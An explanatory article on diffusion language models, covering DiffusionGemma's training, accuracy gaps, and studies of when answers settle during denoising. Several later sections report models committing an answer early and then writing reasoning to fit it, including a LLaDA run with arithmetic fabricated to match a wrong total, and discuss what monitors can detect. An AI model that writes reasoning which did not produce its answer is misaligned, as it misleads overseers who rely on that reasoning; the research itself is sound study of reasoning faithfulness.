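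DiffusionGemma took seven steps to produce 20 digits that depend on one another, but this example doesn't show that it can compress a long calculation into a few steps. The rule produces 0 1 1 over and over, so a model can fill in the rest by repeating the pattern instead of calculating each digit.

### Training for accuracy and speed together

DiffusionGemma gets most of its speed from the second stage of its training, which combines reinforcement learning with sampler distillation. Developers usually do these separately, first rewarding a model for good answers and then training it to reach them in fewer steps. Google DeepMind combined both goals in a single training objective.

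The model acts as its own teacher, first generating answers slowly, with a high limit on the number of steps. Training then rewards good answers and teaches the model to match their quality in fewer steps. As its predictions become more certain, the stopping rule ends each canvas earlier, so the answers it generates for the next round of training also take fewer steps. More training makes the model faster even after the rewards level off.

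This stage raised the average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench by 10 points. It also increased the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20 and nearly halved the length of the answers. Together, these two changes cut the number of passes per answer to roughly an eighth of what it had been.

Some of the improvement came from ending the earlier version's repetition loops. In one physics question from GPQA Diamond, the earlier model derived the correct energy levels, matched them to option B, and checked the result three more times. It then started rereading the options and wrote closing parentheses until it ran out of tokens, without giving an answer. After the second stage, the model derived the same result, checked it twice, and answered B.

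After the second stage specialised the model in few steps, a user willing to wait longer couldn't recover much accuracy by allowing more steps. Before that stage, the model kept improving as the developers raised the step limit to 192, where it was writing close to one token at a time. Afterwards, it improved steadily up to 48 steps and very little beyond that.

### Why DiffusionGemma is still less accurate

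The developers give several reasons for the remaining gap. They adapted a finished autoregressive model instead of training for diffusion from the start, and a limited computing budget kept the first stage of adaptation short. In the second stage, they gave up some accuracy for speed. They also kept Gemma 4's architecture, training settings and mix of data, which may not suit diffusion. The model's answers are also short, so it misses the benefits of longer reasoning.

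Most of these problems could be fixed with more money or time. The training curves support the point about the short first stage, because scores with reasoning were still rising when that stage ended, and were rising faster than scores without reasoning. Part of the gap may still come from writing many tokens at once.

The developers also tested DiffusionGemma writing from left to right with the same weights, which helps separate these explanations. These are the mean scores over the seven benchmarks, calculated from the report's results:

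| Weights and way of writing | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, diffusion | 80.8 | 72.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, left to right | 86.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 4, left to right | 89.3 | 83.9 |

With reasoning on, generating text left to right recovers 5.5 of the 8.5 points. About two thirds of the gap therefore comes from how the model generates text, and the rest from the retraining. The effect is largest on AIME, where generating left to right with the same weights raises the score from 69.1 to 84.2. On LiveCodeBench it recovers only 2.3 of 8 points, so most of the loss in programming seems to come from the retraining.

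Some of the improvement may come from additional reasoning, since DiffusionGemma's answers are about 30% longer when it writes left to right. With reasoning turned off, writing left to right recovers less than a third of the gap, probably in part because Gemma 4's answers are so much longer in that mode. Still, the AIME result shows that DiffusionGemma's weights contain much of the ability that its diffusion mode doesn't use.

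Other models lose less accuracy when they write fewer tokens at a time. Fu and colleagues found that Nemotron performs almost equally well whether it writes by diffusion or left to right. But Google measured only 1.79 tokens per pass for the 14-billion-parameter version in diffusion mode, compared with 20 for DiffusionGemma. *DreamReasoner-8B* (2026) reports that a diffusion model trained for reasoning performs about as well on mathematics and code as Qwen3-8B with reasoning enabled. So diffusion models can probably reason well, but they have difficulty staying accurate when they write many tokens per pass.

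A second model may also help recover accuracy. In *Diffusion Language Model Parallel Decoding via Product-of-Experts Bridge*, Shi, Trippe and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to draft several continuations and an autoregressive model to check the tokens and choose among the continuations. On difficult mathematics and coding tasks, the combination reached at least 95% of the autoregressive model's performance and ran five times as fast as standard diffusion decoding. It is less clear how much faster it is than the autoregressive model alone, which is the comparison that matters to a user.

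### Cutting steps on multi-step problems

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Surface Reasoning* that writing in parallel conflicts with reasoning in sequence, which they call the parallel-sequential contradiction. If line five of a calculation depends on line four, a model that writes both at once has to guess line five without a finished line four. It can avoid the guess by writing one line at a time, but then it loses the speed of writing in parallel.

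One study tested LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B on BigGSM, a set of multi-step math word problems, varying the number of denoising steps and the maximum answer length from 1 to 1,024. The diffusion models needed at least 25% more steps to match autoregressive models in accuracy and length, and for answers over 256 tokens they sometimes needed twice as many steps as tokens.

Accuracy fell quickly as the number of steps decreased. For answers of about 80 tokens with a maximum length of 128, it fell by more than 10% with 64 steps and by about 40% with 32. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model should take at least as many steps as the planned number of tokens. It would then need at least as many passes as a model that generates one token at a time.

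LLaDA's score on BigGSM also depended on the prompt. Instructing the model to make a plan and then carry it out lowered its score from 48.0 to 31.6, while a prompt designed to encourage parallel work raised it to 55.7. Step-by-step instructions that help autoregressive models can therefore hurt a diffusion model's performance, at least for models of this generation.

DiffusionGemma is an exception to the rule of one step per token. It solves 69% of AIME problems with about 390 passes for 6,445 tokens. It was trained extensively to generate text in few steps, which LLaDA and Dream were not trained to do at all. But the conflict that Chen and colleagues describe remains, since DiffusionGemma solves 84% with the same weights when it generates text left to right.

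Arithmetic seems especially sensitive to committing several tokens at once. *Sumi* (2026) tested an open model that uses uniform diffusion, as DiffusionGemma does, on 30 questions from each of several benchmarks. The model had to commit a fixed number of tokens per step. On two coding sets, it got almost as many answers right with four tokens per step as with one. On the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K, accuracy fell with just two. Thirty questions are too few for precise figures, but the difference fits the explanation that code contains more text a model can fill in independently.

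### Confident guesses in long additions

Samplers usually fill in the most confident predictions first, on the assumption that easy words will help with harder ones. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) tested this assumption on addition problems, where it is clear which digits depend on which.

The sum of 24,441 and 15,556 is 39,997. If the last digit of the first number changes from 1 to 7, the sum becomes 40,003, which differs in every digit. The three middle columns each add up to 9, so a carry from the right passes through all of them and changes the 3 at the front to a 4. A model that uses only the first few columns will write 3 with high confidence. On most sums this method gives the right first digit, because long runs of columns that add up to 9 are rare.

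Kim and No trained a very small masked diffusion model on 20,000 additions of 32-digit numbers. They then had the same model write its answers one digit per step, either filling in the most confident digit first or working from right to left, as people do on paper.

The model solved every test problem when it filled in the digits from right to left, including problems where a carry had to pass through at least 28 columns. When it instead filled in the digits it was most confident about first, it got 0.8% of those long-carry problems wrong. In these mistakes, it filled in the digit at the far end of the carry too early, typically with 82% of the columns in the carry's path still blank, and the digit was off by one.

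The result also holds for a full-sized model. Kim and No tested LLaDA-8B on 200 additions with a run of 28 columns. It got 8.5% wrong when it wrote the highest-confidence digits first and none wrong when it wrote them from right to left.

Training can make the problem worse. Some methods train a model on the partial answers that a confidence-based sampler tends to produce, so that training resembles use. With one such method, PUMA, the error rate on the long additions rose from 0.8% to 9.2%, although the model still made no mistakes when it filled in the digits from right to left. With another, PAPL, which gives more weight to predictions that are already easy, the model solved only 3% of the long additions in either order.

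The model in this experiment committed only one digit per step, so the experiment tests the order of writing. The result matters for parallel writing because parallel samplers choose tokens in much the same way. DiffusionGemma accepts the most certain positions first, and in its second training stage it also learns from answers it generated with its own sampler. It could therefore pick up similar shortcuts, though Kim and No tested only masked diffusion.

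DiffusionGemma can revise tokens within a canvas, which should help if the model later assigns a digit a lower probability. Kim and No tried several methods that blank out and rewrite digits, but the model trained with PUMA still made errors. Only one method nearly restored its accuracy. It blanked out each digit in turn to check it against the rest, which took 33 extra predictions per round of correction.

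The best order for filling in an answer depends on the task. On mazes with long corridors, Kim and No's model solved 100% instead of 93% when it eliminated dead ends first. But on problems that ask for a sum to reach a target number, writing one equation at a time did slightly worse than starting with whatever the model was most confident about. For ordinary reasoning, the best order is harder to tell from the problem than it is for addition.

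### Where refinement helps

The DiffusionGemma developers argue that diffusion has an advantage when later text constrains earlier text, because every position on a canvas can influence every other.

In the developers' simplest example, the prompt is to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer before the working. Without a reasoning trace, Gemma 4 first wrote −1, then calculated −25 and had to correct itself. DiffusionGemma put −25 at the start because it could change the first number while writing the calculation. This is a real difference, but Gemma 4 could also calculate first if it used its reasoning trace. Their other example, a puzzle about a frog crossing a pond, also has reasoning turned off.

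Sudoku is a better test because each number restricts others in its row, column and box, and the puzzle has no natural left-to-right order. The developers fine-tuned DiffusionGemma on Sudoku by training only about 8 million added parameters. It then solved 84.4% of 4,096 puzzles it hadn't seen, up from 0%. The number of steps per canvas fell from 41 to 11 because its predictions became more certain. Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy slightly, to over 85%.

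The starting score of zero exaggerates the improvement. The prompt required only the finished grid, and in the example the developers show, the original model tried to build a grid in its reasoning trace, made mistakes and never gave a final answer. So part of what the model learned was how to answer in the required format.

The result does show that a diffusion model can fill in a whole grid of interdependent numbers in about 11 steps. This fits Kim and No's finding that starting with the cells the model is most confident about works well on Sudoku. Their model filled in 62.9% of the blank cells correctly in that order, compared with 56.5% in random order. Training with PUMA, which had harmed performance on addition, raised the score to 75.3%. Confidence is a good guide here because a cell where the rules allow only one number is both easy to predict and useful for filling in the others.

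It is less certain that diffusion is better than autoregression at Sudoku, because the developers didn't fine-tune Gemma 4 on the same puzzles. An autoregressive model that can write out its working might also learn to solve them. It would probably need far more passes, though, so DiffusionGemma would still be much faster even if the two were equally accurate.

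## Recordings of when the answer settles

A diffusion language model can settle on its answer while most of the reasoning above it is still blank. The finished text doesn't show this, so researchers record the denoising run. At each step, they log the most probable token at each position, its probability, and whether the sampler has committed it.

In the ferry example, these were the leading candidates for four of the eight positions:

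| Position | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Settles in | Sampler commits in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The | The | The | Step 1 | Step 2 |
| 6 | tide | water | tide | tide | Step 3 | Step 3 |
| 7 | was | is | is | is | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| 8 | late | low | high | low | Step 4 | Step 4 |

A candidate settles at the step from which it always matches the finished text. The sampler commits a candidate when it keeps the token for later steps to build on. "Is" settled in step 2, one step before the sampler committed it. "Low" was the top candidate in step 2, but "high" then replaced it, and "low" settled only in step 4. Dating the last position by the first appearance of the right word therefore gives a step two earlier than dating it by when the word settled. Published studies use both methods.

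Kim and Choi (2026), in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, define the settling time as

$$T_{\text{stab}} = \min\{t : \hat{y}_s = y \ \text{for every recorded step } s \ge t\}$$

where $\hat{y}_s$ is the leading candidate at the answer position in step *s* and *y* is the token that ends up there. The commitment time $T_{\text{commit}}$ is the step in which the sampler writes *y* permanently. Nobody can know the settling time until the run is over, because a candidate that has led for fifty steps can still lose its place in the next one.

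### Right answers at the halfway point

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, recorded LLaDA-8B on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. They noted when the leading candidates first matched the correct answer, and counted only runs that ended with the correct answer. On GSM8K, with answers of 256 tokens, these shares of the runs had reached it:

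| Sampler | After a quarter of the steps | After half of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Masks the least confident tokens again, blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with the cue "Answer:" near the end | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Masks random tokens again, one block of 256 | 88.5% | 97.2% |

On MMLU the share at the halfway point was as high as 99%.

The 97% figure comes from random masking, which people have little reason to use because in a test with shorter answers it solved 63.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71.3% when the sampler masked the least confident tokens. Random masking commits half of all positions by the halfway point, so about half of the one-token answers would be in place by then anyway. The figure for a quarter of the steps is more striking, because the right answer already leads in 88.5% of runs when the sampler has committed only a quarter of the positions.

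The block length differs between these settings too. When LLaDA writes in blocks of 32, the sampler takes longer to reach an answer at the end of the text, and until then the model has to predict it across a long stretch of blanks. The cue helps because it marks where the answer goes, so the model only has to work out the number.

In one of the recorded problems, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the model has to find the total number of bolts. Halfway through generation, the draft already ended with "The answer is 3", while the calculation 2/2 = 1 was still blank. This sum is easy enough that the model may not have needed the written calculation.

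### Stopping when the answer looks settled

If the answer is right halfway through, the remaining steps are a waste of time for a user who wants only the answer. Li and colleagues built an early-stopping method, Prophet, on this idea. At each step it measures how far the leading candidates are ahead of the runners-up:

$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\left(L^{(1)}_{t,i} - L^{(2)}_{t,i}\right)$$

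Here *A* is the set of answer positions, and $L^{(1)}$ and $L^{(2)}$ are the two highest raw scores the model gives at a position. A gap of *g* means that the leading candidate is $e^g$ times as probable as the runner-up. On GSM8K, Prophet stops in the first third of the run only if the average gap is at least 8 (odds of about 3,000 to 1). The threshold falls to 5 (150 to 1) in the middle third and 3.5 (33 to 1) in the last. When the average gap reaches the threshold, Prophet fills every remaining blank in a single step.

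This cut LLaDA's steps on GSM8K from 256 to about 160, and accuracy rose from 77.1% to 77.9%. Dream's steps fell by a factor of 3.4 on Sudoku, but LLaDA's fell by a factor of only 1.2 on HumanEval, where the answer is a whole function.

Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025) later reported a less favourable result in *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*. When they ran Prophet with its published settings, LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.8% to 74.3% for a similar reduction in steps. Further steps would therefore have corrected some answers that looked settled.

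Horvitz and colleagues instead write "The answer is" into the canvas before the run starts and reserve the ten positions after it for the answer. At every step, they add up the entropies of those positions. The sum is an upper limit on the model's uncertainty about the answer as a whole, and when it falls below a chosen threshold, the sampler skips the rest of the reasoning and fills in the answer. With a threshold of 0.1, LLaDA ran 1.3 times as fast on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 79.4% to 78.6%. Dream sped up less and lost more accuracy, perhaps because its developers adapted it from an autoregressive model.

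One of their examples shows how little written reasoning an easy problem can need. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each. When LLaDA had to answer without writing any reasoning, it gave $14. With a loose threshold, it stopped after writing "To determine" and gave the correct answer, $18.

These probabilities could also help someone judge a run before it ends. Horvitz and colleagues measured the probability that LLaDA gave to the correct answer partway through its reasoning. It was a better predictor of whether the run would end correctly than the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade reasoning steps. The same measurement on two autoregressive models, Llama and Qwen, was much less predictive until late in the text. A monitor normally doesn't know the correct answer, though, and the model's uncertainty alone was only weakly related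 to success.

### An answer first, then reasons for it

The order in which the sampler may fill positions has a large effect on when the answer arrives. Horvitz and colleagues recorded LLaDA on 500 GSM8K problems with 128 tokens and 128 steps:

| Permitted order | Average step in which the answer appears | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly left to right | 84.3 | 79.0% |
| Any order within blocks of 32 | 82.8 | 76.8% |
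| Any order over the whole text | 16.9 | 53.4% |

Answers came earliest in the setting with the lowest accuracy. Early answers may not be the only cause of the low accuracy, because the sampler also tended to commit end-of-text tokens early in that setting, which left less room for reasoning.

In one of these runs, the model had to find the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. The correct total is $64. By step 10 the draft ended with "Solution: 48" and almost everything before it was blank. By step 20 the model had added "$30 + $18 = 48" in front. It wrote the lines meant to produce 30 and 18 only after that, and one of them gives the price of eight glasses at $5 as "6 * $5 = $30".

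The recording suggests that LLaDA generated the wrong total first and then wrote arithmetic to match it. Someone who read only the finished text would probably conclude that arithmetic mistakes had led to the wrong total. A monitor would therefore need the recording to check whether the reasoning led to the answer.

### How much is blank when the answer settles

Kim and Choi measured this directly on LaViDa, a masked diffusion model that answers questions about images. They gave it a single block of 128 tokens and 64 steps, and suppressed the end-of-text token so that it had to fill the whole canvas. For each run they found the step in which the answer letter settled, and calculated what share of the positions before it was still unwritten:

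| Benchmark | Answer settles | Sampler commits it | Reasoning area unwritten | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V*Bench (finding small details in images) | Step 6.4 | Step 23.7 | 89.4% | 41.9% |
| M³CoT (reasoning in several stages) | Step 0.9 | Step 7.6 | 98.1% | 71.5% |
| ScienceQA (school science) | Step 1.9 | Step 12.1 | 96.2% | 62.5% |

The steps are averages, counted from zero. On M³CoT, the letter typically settled within the first two passes.

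The percentages add little information beyond the settling times. LaViDa writes two tokens per step here, so after two steps it has filled about four of its 128 positions, and nearly all of the reasoning area must be blank. The accuracy on M³CoT is more informative because it shows that these early letters were usually right, so they were more than guesses.

On M³CoT, LaViDa's wrong answers settled about as early as its right ones, with 97.1% of the reasoning area still unwritten for wrong answers and 98.5% for right ones. On GSM8K, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that most of LLaDA's wrong answers were still changing in the last fifth of the steps. They regard this as a safeguard for Prophet, since an answer that keeps changing doesn't trigger an early stop. The difference may come from the tasks, because M³CoT required choosing a letter and GSM8K required calculating a number. Either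 way, a monitor can't assume that a stable answer is correct.

Kim and Choi then repeated the V*Bench test with blocks of 8 tokens instead of 128. The share still unwritten when the answer settled fell from 89.4% to 1.7%. On its face, this suggests that the model now finishes its reasoning before it reaches an answer.

Part of the drop comes from how the log records answers. It includes an answer candidate only once the sampler reaches the block that contains it. With 16 blocks and 64 steps, each block gets four steps if the sampler divides them evenly. The answer's block comes near the end, and the recorded settling time moved from step 6 to step 54. The log would show a settling time around step 54 even if the same letter had led from the first step.

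The model also now predicted the answer with the earlier text already in place, and the recording can't separate these two effects. With short blocks, accuracy fell from 41.9% to 39.8%, mainly because 8.4% of the outputs no longer contained a valid answer.

### Harder answers take longer

Most of these questions are easy, at least for a model that gets them right. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, varied the difficulty in a controlled way. Their problems hide a few numbers in a page of irrelevant text and ask for the result of a formula. They told LLaDA to print the answer before the reasoning, and recorded when the sampler had committed all of the answer's tokens, out of 256 steps:

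| Formula | Average step |
|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10 |
| X + Y − Z | 13 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203 |

The model was less confident about harder answers, so the sampler left them until later even though they came first on the page. When Yu and colleagues made LLaDA write from left to right instead, it committed every kind of answer between steps 10 and 14.

The last row is weak evidence of reasoning before answering, because LLaDA got only one of the hardest problems right. It probably committed its answers to those problems late because it never became confident. The problems with (X + Y) × Z are a better test. Their correct answers came at about step 30 on average, later than for simple sums but still early in the run.

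Recordings of LLaDA or Dream can't establish what happens on very hard questions, because these models can't answer them. In tests by Li and colleagues, LLaDA scored 25.2% on GPQA, the larger question set that includes GPQA Diamond. Guessing at random among the four options would score about 25%.

### The order in which DiffusionGemma accepts tokens

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, studied DiffusionGemma, a stronger model. They logged every call to the part of the sampler that accepts tokens, over 600 runs on six kinds of task, and used a rank correlation to compare the order of acceptance with the order on the page. The correlation is 1 if the sampler works strictly from left to right, 0 if position makes no difference, and −1 if it works strictly from right to left.

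| Task | Order correlation | Tokens accepted at once | Pairs of tokens accepted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| HumanEval | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| Short factual questions | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| JSON (structured data) | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

DiffusionGemma therefore tends to write from left to right, except in JSON, where the brackets and labels are predictable wherever they appear. For comparison, a sampler that finished each group of 16 tokens before starting the next would score about 0.95 on the four tasks with longer outputs.

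The order is much stricter across larger groups of tokens. When Asaria and colleagues put the GSM8K tokens into groups of 4, the correlation between groups was 0.59, and with groups of 64 it was 0.91. So a conclusion at the end of a canvas tends to come after the reasoning at the beginning. But a batch of 25 tokens can hold both a result and the working behind it, and the log doesn't show which the model worked out first.

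Asaria and colleagues describe DiffusionGemma as a masked model, but according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* it uses uniform diffusion, so the sampler can withdraw a token after accepting it. They logged only the first time the sampler accepted each position. They counted 4,524 later withdrawals, and only 220 of the 600 runs had none. The order was similar in those 220 runs, so withdrawn tokens don't explain the result.

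However, the sampler could accept one number early and replace it later, as DiffusionGemma did in its developers' example of an answer printed before the calculation. This recording of first acceptances therefore shows the order in which DiffusionGemma drafts its text, but not when its answers settle.

The recordings do contain a measure of confidence. On GSM8K, Asaria and colleagues sorted the runs by the entropy of the tokens when the sampler accepted them, with lower entropy meaning more confidence. Every answer in the most confident third was correct, compared with 67% in the middle third and 62% in the least confident. On factual questions, confidence had no detectable relation to correctness, although only nine answers were wrong. The difference is plausible because a false date can be as easy to predict as a true one, while a calculation that goes wrong may leave tokens that don't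 fit together.

Even the GSM8K result is tentative. DiffusionGemma got 76% right in these runs, compared with 96% in its developers' tests, and Gemma 4 also scored unusually low, at 70%. The test setup probably cut off or misread some answers, so low confidence may partly have identified unfinished runs.

For long answers, the recordings of LLaDA and LaViDa are an imperfect guide to DiffusionGemma. Those models' drafts included the answer's position from the first step. If DiffusionGemma reasons over eight canvases, the position of the final answer doesn't exist until it has frozen the first seven. It could still compute the answer early and keep generating text that doesn't reveal it, but an autoregressive model could do that too.

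### Autoregressive models also settle early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in two large autoregressive models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. These models have no answer position to record, so the researchers cut the reasoning off at various points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small classifier, read the model's internal activations.
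- The model itself had to answer at once, without finishing its reasoning.
- Another language model, acting as a monitor, read the text so far and judged whether it pointed to an answer.

On a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor could identify the answer only much later. In 215 of 522 runs, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence was above 90% immediately, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

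On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, the probe started near chance, and for DeepSeek-R1 its accuracy rose at almost the same rate as the monitor's. For GPT-OSS the probe kept an advantage, though a smaller one than on MMLU. Stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

Answers can therefore settle early in both kinds of model, and this seems to depend heavily on whether the question needs working out. Early settling is easier to observe in diffusion models because the leading answer is part of their ordinary output, whereas Boppana and colleagues needed either access to the activations and a trained probe, or extra runs of the model.

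Early commitment is a problem specific to diffusion. DeepSeek-R1 can't write its final answer until it has finished reasoning, so the reasoning can still change the answer. In a question about Python, the probe favoured the answer for version 2 until the model wrote that the question was about version 3, and then both the probe and the text switched. If LLaDA's standard sampler has already committed an answer, later reasoning like this can't change it.

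### Whether the later text still matters

The recordings don't establish that reasoning written after the answer has settled has no effect on that answer. Each one shows only a single run, not what would have happened if the text had come out differently.

In the ferry ticket example, 288 and 60 passengers pay 5 euros each, so the total is 1,740. Suppose 1,740 leads from step 3 onwards and the sampler commits "288" in step 6. If the sampler had committed "280" instead, the model might have changed the total to 1,700, but the recording doesn't show whether it would have.

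A settled candidate may also have only a narrow lead. A candidate with a probability of 40% counts as settled even if the runner-up has 35%, as long as their order never changes. The text written in the meantime may be what keeps it ahead.

The model may have done some reasoning even while the reasoning area is blank. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) point out in *Answer First, Reason Later* that every denoising step processes the full question, so an answer committed after a few steps may come from several complete passes through the network. The log records the order in which tokens become visible, which may differ from the order in which the network worked things out.

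There is some evidence that the model keeps using the question after its answer has settled. Kim and Choi compared the predictions of a vision version of Nemotron with and without the image at each step. The image made the most difference to the reasoning text at around steps 26 to 31, while the answers had settled at around steps 11 to 15. The model was still using the image to write its explanation, though this doesn't show that the explanation could have changed the answer.

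Researchers have to intervene in a run to find that out. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) examines whether a decision still responds to evidence that arrives after the model has committed an answer or a rationale. Yeom and colleagues kept the model from filling in the answer position until about halfway through the run, which raised accuracy on all three models they tested.

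## Experiments that change the order of writing

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning, or when the model may commit its answer, and checking whether the answer changes.

The simplest intervention is to leave the reasoning out. LLaDA-8B got 45.7% of 247 GSM8K questions right when Yeom and colleagues told it to give only the final answer, and 77.7% when they let it reason first. Writing out the reasoning helps with these problems, even though many of the answers settle early.

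Reasoning before answering helps less on some other tasks. Kim and Choi gave DiffusionGemma questions about small details in images and asked it either to reason first or to reply with only a letter. Accuracy was 53.9% with reasoning and 58.6% without, mainly because more of the short replies contained a valid answer. Among valid answers, the model was right 64.0% of the time with reasoning and 64.4% without.

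### Filling only the nearest gaps

Yeom and colleagues changed the order of writing with a rule they call frontier gating. The model still predicts every blank on the canvas, but the sampler may commit a token at position *i* only if

$$i < f(t) + w$$

where $f(t)$ is the left-most blank at step *t* and *w* is the width of a window, normally 16 positions. With a window of two, the sampler in the ferry example could have filled in "The" and "ferry" in the first step, but it couldn't have jumped ahead to "because". The rule leaves the model, the prompt and the number of tokens per step unchanged.

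They tested the rule on LLaDA-8B with 1,069 further GSM8K questions, using a 512-position canvas and 512 steps. One prompt told the model only how to phrase its final answer, and the other also asked it to think step by step.

| Prompt | Accuracy in any order | Accuracy with frontier gating | Answer first, in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 76.9% | 82.5% | 15.9% |
| Format and "step by step" | 74.3% | 83.2% | 24.5% |

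The last column gives the share of runs in which the sampler committed the answer before the median token of the reasoning printed above it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made this more common. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, because in an earlier sample the median reply was 277 tokens with one prompt and 284 with the other.

Frontier gating helped most when the model had written the answer first. With the format-only prompt, it corrected 59.5% of the wrong answers from answer-first runs and 16.4% of the other wrong answers. This suggests that committing to an answer early caused some of the mistakes, but the two groups of questions may also differ in other ways.

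On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the length of the canvas made a large difference. Yeom and colleagues also tested Dream-7B and LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with further training on human preferences. Each cell below gives the median share of the reasoning that the model wrote after its answer when it could write in any order, followed by the gain in accuracy from frontier gating, in percentage points:

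| Canvas length | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80%, +9.3 | 84%, +13.0 | 2%, +3.2 |
| 512 | 77%, +8.1 | 80%, +6.9 | 2%, +2.4 |
| 1,024 | 2%, +0.4 | 6%, +4.9 | 1%, +5.3 |

On short canvases, the two LLaDA models wrote most of their reasoning around an answer that could no longer change, which also wasted space. LLaDA-8B solved 29.6% of the problems with frontier gating on a canvas of 256 positions, and 27.5% without it on a canvas twice as long.

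Individual runs on long canvases varied a good deal around the medians. At 1,024 positions, about 43% of LLaDA-8B's runs still wrote at least a tenth of the reasoning after the answer.

Dream's results differ in that it gained from the rule even though it wrote almost nothing after its answers. At 1,024 positions, much of the gain came from 54 runs that filled the whole canvas and got the answer wrong. Without those runs, the gain is only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Dream usually reasons before it answers, possibly because it was adapted from an autoregressive model.

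Yeom and colleagues tried windows from 1 to 128 positions on LLaDA-8B. Every width gave higher accuracy than unrestricted writing, but accuracy didn't rise steadily as the answer came later. The rule made no clear difference on two sets of programming problems, where the solution is a function with no short final answer that the sampler could commit separately from the rest.

A gentler method also works. Kim, Kang and Choi (2026), in *Thinking Diffusion*, lowered the model's confidence at late positions during the early steps instead of blocking those positions:

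$$\tilde{C}_j = C_j\,[1 - \gamma(1-\tau)\,r_j]$$

Here $C_j$ is the confidence at position *j*, $r_j$ is how far along the text that position lies (from 0 to 1), $\tau$ is how much of the run is over, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is largest for the end of the text at the start of the run and falls to zero by the last step. The penalty raised LaViDa's accuracy by 0.5 to 2.1 points on four sets of image questions. LaViDa answered early mainly when it had few tokens to fill. With 64 tokens and 32 steps, it produced over 30% of its answers before the seventh step, while with 256 tokens and 128 steps most answers came much later.

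### Holding back one answer

Frontier gating changes the timing of every token, so its gains don't show that the timing of the answer itself matters. Yeom and colleagues therefore ran a second test that delayed only one token.

The researchers turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions with four numbers of similar size as the options. The canvas started with the label "Reasoning:", 280 blanks, the label "Final answer:" and one blank for the answer letter. In one condition, they prevented the sampler from filling in the letter until step 140, about halfway through the run. In the comparison condition, they instead held back one reasoning token until the same step. They chose a token that the sampler would normally have filled in at about the same time as the answer.

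| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Gain over the reasoning delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 2.2 points |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | 13.9 points |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying a reasoning token. These models pass only the draft from one step to the next, so the text written in the meantime must have changed the answers. The written reasoning can therefore affect the answer, at least if it is written before the answer.

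Delaying the answer changed the chosen letter in 7.2% of LLaDA-8B's runs and 24.7% of Dream's. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but 1.2% of LLaDA-8B's answers and 3.6% of Dream's went from right to wrong.

Yeom and colleagues caution that a reserved slot makes the models commit to an answer unusually early. LLaDA-8B filled in the letter about 2% of the way through the run, compared with 23% for its answers on MATH-500. For Dream, the figures were 0.7% and 42%. The gains may therefore be smaller in ordinary writing, where the answer has no marked place.

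The test also seems to have needed little written reasoning, since LLaDA-8B scored 86.7% without any delay, choosing the letter after only about six passes. The wrong options came from other questions, so a rough estimate was probably often enough to rule them out. Dream's low score is harder to explain, because it did better than LLaDA-8B on MATH-500.

It is also unclear whether the answer is special because it concludes the reasoning or because it influences many other tokens. The comparison matched the two delayed tokens for timing but not for influence. Delaying other influential words, such as an intermediate result, would help distinguish these explanations.

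### When waiting makes the answer worse

A similar delay had the opposite effect in fact-checking. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, gave LLaDA-8B 500 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC data set and evidence for or against each one. The model had 64 tokens to give a verdict of true or false and a short justification. It chose its verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first.

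Devasier then kept the verdict blank until the model had written a set share of the text:

| Share written before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The first quarter probably made no difference because it was mostly brackets and labels. After that, the model often started with the right verdict as its leading candidate, then switched to the wrong one as it wrote more of the justification. Devasier calls this refinement drift.

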